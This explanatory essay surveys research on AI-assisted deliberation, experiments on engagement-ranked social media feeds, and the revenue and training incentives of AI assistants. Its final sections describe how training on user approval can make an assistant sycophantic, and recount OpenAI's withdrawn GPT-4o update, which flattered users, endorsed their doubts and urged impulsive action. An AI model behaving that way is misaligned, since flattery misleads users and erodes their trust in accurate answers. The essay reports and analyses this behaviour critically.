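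They argue that deliberation works in small groups. Participants in well-run forums learn about the issue, often moderate their views and become more willing to accept a decision they opposed. But deliberation is hard to extend to large groups. A citizens' assembly, which brings together a sample of the public to study an issue and make recommendations, typically has between 50 and 200 members. When a government invites everyone to comment on a proposed rule, thousands may write in, but they don't answer one another and officials struggle to read all the comments.

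Enríquez and colleagues sort the obstacles to good discussion online into four kinds of "friction":

- Cognitive frictions come from the limits of attention and reasoning. People can't absorb a long policy debate, and they look for evidence that supports what they already think. They also count repetition as confirmation, so five articles based on the same source can feel like five separate pieces of evidence.
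- Social frictions come from relations between groups. Partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are and become hostile in advance. If they believe the other side is about to break democratic rules, they may feel justified in breaking them first. People also hide doubts that their own side would punish.
- Platform-design frictions come from features such as unlimited comments, which let a few people dominate, and direct replies, which make personal attacks easy. Accounts with large followings get more exposure and so gain still more followers.
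- Market frictions come from advertising, which rewards a platform for keeping people scrolling even when the discussion is bad.

These frictions make one another worse. A reader with too much to take in falls back on party loyalty, the site's design puts the angriest opponents in front of them, and the company profits from the reaction.

AI matters here mainly because it lowers costs. A traditional forum that doubles in size needs roughly twice as many facilitators and more rooms. Once an online platform with AI moderation exists, another participant costs little more than the extra computing. The price of a model's answer of a given quality has also fallen roughly tenfold each year.

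Enríquez and colleagues describe three jobs that models could do at that price. A model can prompt participants to explain their reasons before they join the discussion. It can group and summarise thousands of comments, which would otherwise take a team. It can also flag abuse, suggest calmer wording and direct people to comments they have not seen. Translation and simpler wording could open the discussion to people whom a normal public meeting excludes.

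They think AI's role should be limited. It should respect people's freedom to make up their own minds, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal chance to contribute, and support citizens' participation without replacing it. They therefore prefer AI that finds agreement among statements people have written over AI that writes the agreement itself, as the Habermas Machine does. So even supporters of AI deliberation disagree about one of its best-known tools.

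The cost argument has gaps. Summaries by LLMs tend to leave out minority opinions, which would be a serious fault in a tool meant to let more people be heard. Even if computing is cheap, participants still have to read, write and think, and Enríquez and colleagues say this work can't be hurried without losing the benefit. They also admit that users may prefer agreement to challenge, so a platform that follows their principles could lose its audience to one that doesn't.

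Karpf would add that few people wanted to deliberate to begin with. But the forums he described may have been empty because frictions made online politics tiring and unpleasant. If so, removing the frictions should bring people in, whereas if Karpf is right, a better forum will mostly improve the experience of people who already like forums.

### Fishkin's trilemma

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) begins with the waiting list for kidney transplants in the United States. Patients, doctors and advocates disagreed about how to weigh age, urgency and time spent waiting. Repeated consultations with them led to a new formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

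Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, explain why good consultation is hard using a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin, who identified three aims that are difficult to achieve together. These are participation (as many people as possible take part), equality (each person's voice counts the same) and deliberation (people think carefully about the issue). A national vote achieves participation and equality, but voters may not have considered the question. An open online forum can combine participation with deliberation, though organised or confident people may dominate it. A deliberative poll gives a representative sample balanced briefings and trained facilitators, which achieves equality and deliberation, but only for a few hundred people.

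An AI mediator might ease the conflict by making careful discussion possible for more people. The main technical limit is how much text an LLM can consider at once, and that amount grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. But a model that reads a thousand opinions might produce a statement that is bland or based partly on opinions nobody expressed, and it would be hard for anyone to check the statement against what people wrote.

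Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A town could divide 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten, and the mediator would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and finally combine the ten results. Each of the 111 summaries would draw on at most ten texts, and residents could inspect any of them. But this method could lose minority views. Suppose one resident in ten holds a certain view, and these residents are spread evenly across the tables. If every table's statement leaves that view out, the opinion of 100 residents disappears in the first round.

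To give members an equal say, Tessler and colleagues rely on how the Habermas Machine chooses its statements. One model drafts many candidates, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system then counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner. Because the counting rule is explicit, organisers can inspect or change it, for example to give more weight to a minority. The predictions are harder to inspect. A model that handles standard English better than a dialect will mispredict some members' rankings, so Tessler and colleagues propose letting members see and correct the predictions about them.

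The Habermas Machine does least for the third aim, deliberation. Its designers built it to combine opinions fairly and left aside whether those opinions were well informed. A separate assistant could supply facts or help people put their views into words, though it could also steer them. The members also never speak to one another. That protects shy people and makes frankness easier, but it removes the trust that grows from dealing with opponents in person. Farrell and Han thought this trust had held the Minnesota coalition together. Farrell also argued in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that real democracy is a struggle over power and resources, which deliberation can at best moderate. The trilemma concerns how to hold a good discussion, not whether the people with power will act on it.

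### Tools for checking claims

In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes five proposed tools that would help people judge what they read without joining a discussion. The first would extend X's Community Notes to the whole internet. On X, users write corrections to misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if people across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought's version would use AI to write the notes and predict which ones readers would accept, so that a correction could appear before a falsehood spread. Forethought estimated the cost at one to ten cents a post, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers.

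As people read, a second tool would underline misleading rhetoric, such as a selective quotation or a source that doesn't support the claim. This would cost more. A person reads about 600 sentences an hour, and five checks on each would use about three million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. At 2025 prices, checking an hour of reading would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds.

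The remaining designs would help people decide whom and what to trust. One would score public figures on whether their factual claims matched the sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. Another would test AI models for bias and sycophancy, for example by swapping the political side in a question and checking whether the answer changed. The last would trace a claim back through its citations to the original data. Forethought believed early versions of several tools could already be built, but expected it to be harder to get people to use good tools and distrust bad ones.

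It also argues that small early differences could grow. People with better information and reasoning tools are better at recognising which further tools will help them, so improvements lead to more improvements, as they did during the Scientific Revolution. Bad information can become entrenched in a similar way. A cult that persuades its members to distrust outsiders cuts them off from the people most likely to change their minds. Forethought doesn't predict which direction AI will take, and it accepts that some errors correct themselves.

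The main example in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* is "trust lock-in", in which a popular but mediocre tool keeps recommending itself and becomes as hard to displace as the early social networks were.

One reply to Forethought was that AI is already improving fastest at the wrong things. Developers can train a model in mathematics or programming by automatically rewarding it when a proof is valid or a program runs, but philosophy, long-term strategy and much of economics have no such test. Flattery is quick to test, because users show approval immediately. Models could therefore become much more convincing about politics without their accuracy improving as much.

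Forethought largely accepts the problem. It notes that coding tools are so good partly because it is easy to tell whether code works, and warns that training a model on answers people find helpful could reward persuasion over truth. The objection is weaker against some of Forethought's designs than others. A tool can check whether a senator voted for a bill or whether a cited study contains a figure. It may take years to learn whether a tax cut raised growth, and later events won't settle whether it was fair. Tracing a claim to its source mostly involves questions a tool can check, while judging that a speech is manipulative often requires an opinion about its politics.

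### Where the four views disagree

The two pessimistic views and the two hopeful ones lead to different answers on seven questions of fact:

- Did engagement ranking make political debate worse? Schneier and Sanders blame it heavily, as do Enríquez and colleagues, while Williams thinks it mostly gave people what they already wanted.
- Do AI companies gain more from accurate answers or from pleasing ones? Williams and Hanania expect accuracy to win. Schneier and Sanders expect advertising to spoil chatbots as it spoiled feeds.
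- Do people avoid opposing views when they can, and do they use chatbots to do it? If most do, better tools will reach mainly those who need them least.
- Do conversations with chatbots make people's beliefs more accurate and more alike? Matthews thinks so, but *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits.
- Who gained an audience when anyone could publish? Margolis and Resnick expected established parties and groups to stay on top, whereas Williams thinks popular opinions that editors had excluded gained a great deal.
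- Who controls what platforms and models tell people? Komaitis sees a few companies with almost unchecked power. Hanania thinks an owner who distorts a model too far will ruin it.
- Do tools built for deliberation attract ordinary citizens, improve their discussions and influence decisions? Enríquez and colleagues think good design can achieve much of this, and Karpf expects most people to stay away.

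## Did ranking by engagement damage political debate?

Since 2020, researchers have tested the effects of engagement ranking by changing what tens of thousands of people see in their feeds. They have good evidence that the ranking shows people angrier and more partisan posts than they would otherwise see. Its effect on how people feel about their political opponents looks small, at least over weeks or months.

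### How a feed orders posts

Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes how a typical platform chooses which posts to show. Its software removes clearly illegal material, picks candidate posts for each user, ranks them and places advertisements between them. Keeping people entertained is too vague a goal for software to rank posts by, so engineers use actions they can count instead.

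For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. Twitter's ranking used ten such predictions in April 2023, including whether the user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set for that action, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

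Here is an example with invented numbers. A user has a 10 percent chance of liking a calm post about a tax bill and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. The same user has a 6 percent chance of liking a hostile post about the bill and a 4 percent chance of replying. The company gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 15:

- Calm post: (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.25
- Hostile post: (1 × 0.06) + (15 × 0.04) = 0.66

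The hostile post ranks first, even though the user is less likely to like it. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the calm post would rank first, with a score of 0.11 to the hostile post's 0.10. The order flips once a reply is worth more than about 1.3 likes, so a company can make a feed much more hostile by adjusting one number, even if no one at the company wants that result.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has weighted predicted replies up to 27 times more heavily than predicted likes. People often reply to a post because they object to it. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used an LLM to label the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. Users mostly followed accounts that shared their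 values (an average correlation of 0.30). But among the posts from these accounts, those the ranking favoured tended to express values the user did not hold (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study, the ranking slightly favoured posts that matched Republican users' values.

The researchers suspect a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that annoy them, and the software treats the replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. People's likes and reposts usually went to posts that matched their values, but Democrats' replies on average went to posts that didn't. This part of the evidence is thin, because only 149 participants produced any analysable engagement, and replies made up less than 7 percent of it. Epstein and colleagues say an experiment is still needed to test the loop.

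### What Twitter's ranking amplified

A feed could be angry because of Twitter's ranking or because its owner follows angry people. To separate these causes, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all of their tweets in a random order.

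The ranked tweets were 0.24 SD more partisan than the newest ones and expressed 0.24 SD more hostility to the other political side. The people who wrote them also seemed angrier, by 0.47 SD across all tweets and 0.75 SD across political ones. After reading a political tweet that the ranking had chosen, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own. They reported these feelings immediately after reading a single tweet, and the effects may have faded by the next day.

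Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. If Williams is right that ranking gives people what they want, participants should have preferred the tweets it chose. Overall they did, but only by 0.06 SD, and among political tweets they preferred the newest ones to the ranked ones by 0.18 SD. Williams could reply that people describe themselves to researchers as more high-minded than they are, and that in Twitter's own tests people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Still, many people slow down to look at a car crash without wanting more car crashes, and a system that learns only from what people look at can't distinguish what they want more of from what they don't.

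Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted was not ideal for deliberation either. The researchers re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Those twenty or so tweets may have included few civil posts by opponents to promote. But Williams has a point, because people who dislike hostility in their feeds seem to mind it less when it is aimed at someone else.

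A more artificial experiment tested whether ranking affects what people believe. Jason Burton and colleagues had 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts about political and social topics, then showed 1,000 others feeds of three posts selected in different ways. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, the feeds of posts popular with the reader's own political side left people with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. Readers also rated these feeds as more "insightful". A bridging feed increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Reading three posts in one sitting is not much like using Facebook for months, but the ratings suggest that users may not notice when a feed misinforms them.

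### Switching the ranking off

The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, which owns both, let academics change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), led by Andy Guess of Princeton University, compared users who kept their normal feed with users given a chronological one, which showed the newest posts first. The trial covered more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram.

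The people with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms, and they saw more politics and more material from untrustworthy sources. But on Facebook they also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, and more from moderate friends. None of this had a detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. Removing posts that friends had reshared, in a second trial, did not reduce polarization either, and it left people knowing less about politics (Reason 2023). A third trial reduced posts from like-minded sources and had no effect on attitudes. In *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concluded that the results showed the limits of trying to depolarize people by changing their feeds.

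Critics later pointed out that during the trial, after the election, Facebook made a series of temporary emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* showed that these changes reduced the misinformation seen by the control group, who still had the ranked feed. Readers could therefore have concluded from the trial that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. The criticism is strongest on misinformation. It doesn't show that the trial missed an effect on attitudes, but it does mean the trial compared chronological feeds with an unusually careful version of Facebook's ranking.

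A more general problem with using a chronological feed to judge engagement ranking is that switching to one changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Someone who sees fewer insults but more politics, some of it from unreliable sites, may end up feeling much the same as before.

Taking people off a platform has had more effect than changing the order of their posts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, describe two experiments in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook. Deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivation during the 2020 election lowered reported support for Donald Trump, but not by enough to pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook lose its friends, groups, arguments and news as well as its ranking,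 so these results show that something about being on Facebook mattered, but not whether it was the ranking.

### Switching the ranking on

The participants in all of Meta's trials had already been using ranked feeds, often for years. Gauthier and colleagues studied what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought the company, X let users choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, without X's cooperation, and paid them to use one tab, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed both of the study's surveys.

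About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. When they switched to the ranked feed, their opinions moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents.

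Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no measurable effect on people's opinions, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many participants.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by looking at whom people followed. X's "For you" tab ranks posts and includes some from accounts a user doesn't follow. Posts from news organisations appeared there 58 percent less often than in the chronological feed, and posts from political activists 27 percent more often. Conservative posts appeared about 20 percent more often and liberal ones 3 percent more often. People new to the ranked feed came across conservative activists there and began to follow some of them. Those activists' posts would still appear after a person switched back, because the chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. To check this, the researchers collected some participants'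 chronological feeds at the end of the study. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never switched.

If this is right, the Meta trials could have found no effect even if Facebook's ranking had earlier changed people's politics, because users kept the connections it had helped them make. One reason for caution is that the people who had chosen the chronological feed already differed from other users in being slightly older, more often college-educated and heavier users of X. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a stronger wish to control what one sees. Many of these people had probably also used the ranked feed at some point, since it was X's default.

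The experiment also gives only limited support to the case against engagement ranking. X's ranking moved opinions in one direction, but that doesn't show that it made debate more hostile. Affective polarization did not change when people switched the ranking on or when they switched it off. The accounts people followed can't explain that result, because people who had just started using the ranked feed did not come to dislike the other party more. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too rigid to change in seven weeks.

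### Changing only the hostile posts

A more precise test leaves a platform's ranking in place and moves only the hostile posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X with their browser extension in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and later published the experiment in *Science*. An LLM scored political posts on eight themes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these themes counted as hostile, and they made up about one in ten posts in participants' ordinary feeds.

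The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants. The first three days served as a baseline. For the next week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added some to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same. Most participants said they had not noticed any effect.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Either true effect could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to more than four degrees. The two estimates are also oddly similar in size, given that one group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts and the other only 23 percent more. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers detected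 no difference in emotions when they surveyed people afterwards.

These results show that hostile posts can make people dislike the other party more, but not that engagement ranking puts those posts in people's feeds. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Real feeds may therefore be less lopsided than the invented example above, and ranking may add hostility mainly by showing people more political posts. However, earlier studies found that hostile posts attract more engagement, so the question remains open.

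Participants who saw fewer hostile posts used X about as often as their control group, and liked and reposted at similar rates. If they had wanted hostile posts, some should have scrolled further to find them or stopped using the site. But where the two groups differed, the participants who saw fewer hostile posts always engaged slightly less, and a larger trial might have confirmed a small loss.

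That larger trial was the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, held a competition for better ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. They tested them on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers, over six months around the 2024 election. The five methods were quite different:

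- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes, such as liberals taking a typically conservative position.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that an LLM predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value, which is a form of bridging.
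- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

Taken together, the methods reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party less warmly. Only two of the methods had a statistically significant effect individually. Moving up constructive posts while moving down insults reduced polarization by 0.042 SD, and adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD. The methods had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds included extra news.

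The effect is close to the smallest the trial could detect. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and the result for polarization only just passed the usual threshold for significance. But the effect was in the same direction for all five methods, and Piccardi and colleagues had found one of similar size using a different approach. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also argues that the effect should be taken seriously because a platform could leave a new ranking in place indefinitely. One-off exercises, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but their effect wears off.

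The commercial results were mixed. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The researchers don't know why. If X had already been ranking posts to maximize the time people spent there, any change should have reduced that time, so the company may have been tolerating some hostility that didn't keep people on the site longer. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially those whose feeds contained more news or stereotype-breaking posts, which suggests that changes that reduce hostility can make a feed less pleasant to read.

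William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders create them. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that engagement ranking increased moral outrage more than any other type of content, by nearly 80 percent after the election compared with the chronological feed. Political posts rose by 57 percent, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026).

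This study is the most direct evidence that engagement ranking itself increases outrage, because the researchers knew exactly how each feed worked. Users with the engagement feed also came to overestimate how much people in their network disliked the other party. But they did not post, like or share differently, and hardly any of them engaged with toxic posts. A summary of the study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, adds that their positions on issues did not become detectably more extreme, and that the most active 5 percent of participants accounted for 75 percent of all engagement with toxic posts.

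That concentration complicates Williams's argument about demand. On Bluesky, the outrage in the engagement feed mostly reflected the clicks and replies of a small part of the audience, which influenced what everyone else saw. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. Kellogg Insight describes the third feed as merely turning down the loudest accounts, but it also moved toxic posts down directly, so people would be expected to see fewer of them. Bluesky's users lean left and may have been less attached to partisan fighting than people on X.

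### When everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of individual users while the rest of the platform stayed the same. If a senator has a million followers and 300 of them are in a trial that ranks insults lower, an insult posted by the senator's staff reaches nearly as many people as before, so the staff have no reason to change their tone. If the platform ranked insults lower for everybody, the staff would see their audience shrink and might try something else, and journalists choosing headlines would face the same change. An experiment on a few thousand people can't detect these effects, because the treatment and control groups both read posts written by the same politicians, newspapers and friends.

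People seem to learn what a ranking rewards. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a feedback loop in which users want attention and status, so they repeat whatever the software has promoted. Milli and colleagues note that if years of engagement ranking taught people to write angrier posts, those posts also appear in chronological feeds, so comparing the two kinds of feed understates the harm.

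Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would do more good than their trial did. They could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and other experiments suggest that less polarized users share less polarizing material. Their guess is reasonable, but people would also adapt in unwelcome ways. A campaign could learn to write posts that an LLM scores as compassionate, and the angriest users could move to another site.

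Researchers can simulate such an experiment if companies won't run one. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built an artificial platform with 500 users, each played by an LLM given a profile from a survey of American voters. Users could write posts about news stories, repost and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, about 92 percent of the follows were between users on the same political side. The most popular tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts than moderate ones.

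Larooij and Törnberg's basic version relied partly on engagement ranking, although they say that these problems arose without it. Half of the posts each user saw came from people they followed, and the other half were popular posts by strangers. A better test is the version that showed the strangers' posts in chronological order. The most-followed user then had 56 followers on average instead of 203, so engagement ranking had caused much of the inequality in attention. But the political sorting did not diminish, and the link between extreme views and popularity grew stronger. The researchers suggest that extreme posts stand out more in a feed of ordinary ones.

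They also tried a bridging method. It weakened the link between partisanship and popularity and slightly increased follows across party lines, but attention became a little more concentrated because a few high-scoring posts appeared everywhere. They conclude that the cause is how networks grow. People repost what provokes them, and their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, so provocative users gain followers with or without a ranking.

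The simulation shows only that this could happen. An LLM told to behave like a 60-year-old Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real person would, because it has learned how people write about partisans as well as how partisans behave. Real people also follow friends, football clubs and comedians. The Bluesky experiment, which involved real users, found much less outrage in a chronological feed than in a ranked one.

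### How much of the failure it explains

The strongest evidence against engagement ranking concerns what people see. Milli's and Brady's teams found that it greatly increased anger and outrage, on two platforms and with two methods, and people didn't want the political tweets it picked. On Bluesky, it also made others seem more hostile than they were. This damages political debate by making it harder for citizens to judge what their opponents think, even if their own opinions stay the same.

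Ranking by engagement explains much less of the rise in affective polarization. The gap between Americans' ratings of the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or roughly 24 degrees in total. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reversed 1.5 degrees of that. Much of the increase also came before Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and some of it came before the web. Platform-wide effects could make ranking's share several times larger than the trials suggest, but ranking would still be unlikely to be the main cause. These experiments hardly examined the other consistent harm on the web, falling trust in institutions. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a slight rise in trust, but it was trust in other people.

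So Schneier and Sanders are right that the business model made online debate worse, and Williams is right that removing it would leave most of the hostility in place. The evidence gives less support to his claim about demand, since people whose feeds became calmer did not abandon X, and those on Bluesky enjoyed the calmer feeds. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about politicians, journalists and other people who write for large audiences, whom none of the trials could study.

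To settle that, a company would have to change the ranking for whole countries or regions, chosen at random, and keep the change in place through at least one full election cycle. Politicians and local news outlets mostly write for people in one place, so they would have a reason to adapt. Researchers would need to measure the tone of what they publish as well as how citizens feel about one another. Researchers would also need a record of every other change to the software, to avoid a repeat of 2020. Within each region, the company could give some new members a chronological feed from their first day, before a ranking had influenced whom they followed.

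Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building open-source ranking tools for Bluesky, but people will choose those feeds themselves, and those who do may already be calmer. If politicians in regions with a new ranking became noticeably less hostile, and voters then did too, engagement ranking would deserve much more of the blame than present evidence supports. If the politicians didn't change, companies could still improve what people see, but the main causes of the hostility would lie elsewhere.

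## Are AI assistants rewarded for accuracy or for pleasing users?

Unlike most social media companies, AI companies have several kinds of income, and some of it depends on their assistants doing the work correctly. But they train their assistants partly on what people say they like, and people tend to like being agreed with. An assistant can therefore learn to flatter even if its developer has never sold advertising.

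### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's main sources of revenue are consumer subscriptions, contracts with businesses, fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. Since February 2026, the company has shown ads to some users of the free version and the cheaper paid plans.

At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) put the rate at $3 billion by early December, although that figure followed the Cyber Monday sales and may not last. Advertising is still a small part of the business, since OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was $20 billion, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. But it is growing quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands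 ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October.

These sources of income reward different things. A subscriber pays the same for ten questions a month as for a thousand, and every question adds to the company's computing bill. Subscriptions therefore reward a company for getting people to renew, not for taking up their time. People may renew because they get accurate answers or because they get pleasant ones. Businesses have more reason to care about accuracy, as Williams argued. Developers pay by the amount of text a model processes, which rewards the company for encouraging heavy use, but they can switch to a competitor if the model makes too many mistakes.

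Advertising rewards time spent less directly in ChatGPT than in a feed. A feed can show an advertisement after every few posts, so more scrolling gives the company more advertising space to sell. ChatGPT's system looks for advertisements that fit the conversation, and most advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, so a short conversation about buying a suitcase probably earns OpenAI more than a long one about philosophy.

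Political conversations may earn no advertising revenue directly. Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026) reported that ads would not appear near political or health topics. But someone who enjoys being told they are right about immigration may come back later to ask about suitcases, and that conversation could carry ads. In some countries, depending on the user's settings, the system can also use a person's wider ChatGPT activity to select ads.

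Schneier and Sanders worried that users would not be able to tell a paid recommendation from an honest one. OpenAI says that it labels advertisements, keeps them apart from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising software is separate from the system that writes the reply. It turns the conversation into search queries and looks for possible matches, while a language model reads the chat and suggests candidate ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that the software also runs auctions.

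This separation should stop a suitcase maker from paying for a mention in an answer, but OpenAI can still train the model to be the kind of companion people return to. The company also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to deal with users inside ChatGPT, which could make it harder to tell answers from advertisements. Its rival Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising.

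### How approval becomes a reward

An AI company has to decide what a good answer is, whatever it sells. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains an existing language model further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

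A common way to turn liking into a number is to show people two answers and ask which is better. Developers then give each answer a reward, r, chosen so that the rewards predict people's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same reward, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being the one people prefer.

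Suppose a user complains that a new bus lane has ruined the town's shops, but their sales have not changed. One answer agrees with the user, and the other points out the sales figures. If raters choose the agreeable answer 60 percent of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Training raises the expected reward but also penalises the model for moving away from where it started. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. In the standard theory, the best compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to:

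starting probability × exp(r/β)

If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1 in favour of the agreeable answer, so the model would agree with the user 98 percent of the time, even though four raters in ten preferred to hear about the figures. With β at 1, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1, the same as the raters' own split. A weak preference among raters can therefore become a near-certainty in the model if the developer trains hard enough for it.

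This is an idealisation, because developers can only estimate the rewards, usually stop training before the model reaches the theoretical optimum, and mix in other signals. Adjusting one of those signals can reverse the result, as with the weight that X gives to replies. If a fact-checking signal adds 0.5 to the reward of the answer with the figures, and β is still 0.1, that answer becomes the favourite by about 2.6 to 1. If an engineer halves the bonus to 0.25, the agreeable answer is favoured by nearly 5 to 1.

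In a 2024 paper quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic called sycophancy a general behaviour of AI assistants, "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses". Training assistants to sound warmer can also make them more likely to agree with users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test that put the same questions to ordinary models and to versions trained to be warmer, with and without a mistaken belief from the user. This let the researchers separate errors caused by the user's belief from errors the model would have made anyway.

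### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, each of which had looked useful by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Halving the bonus in the bus lane example has roughly the same effect, though OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

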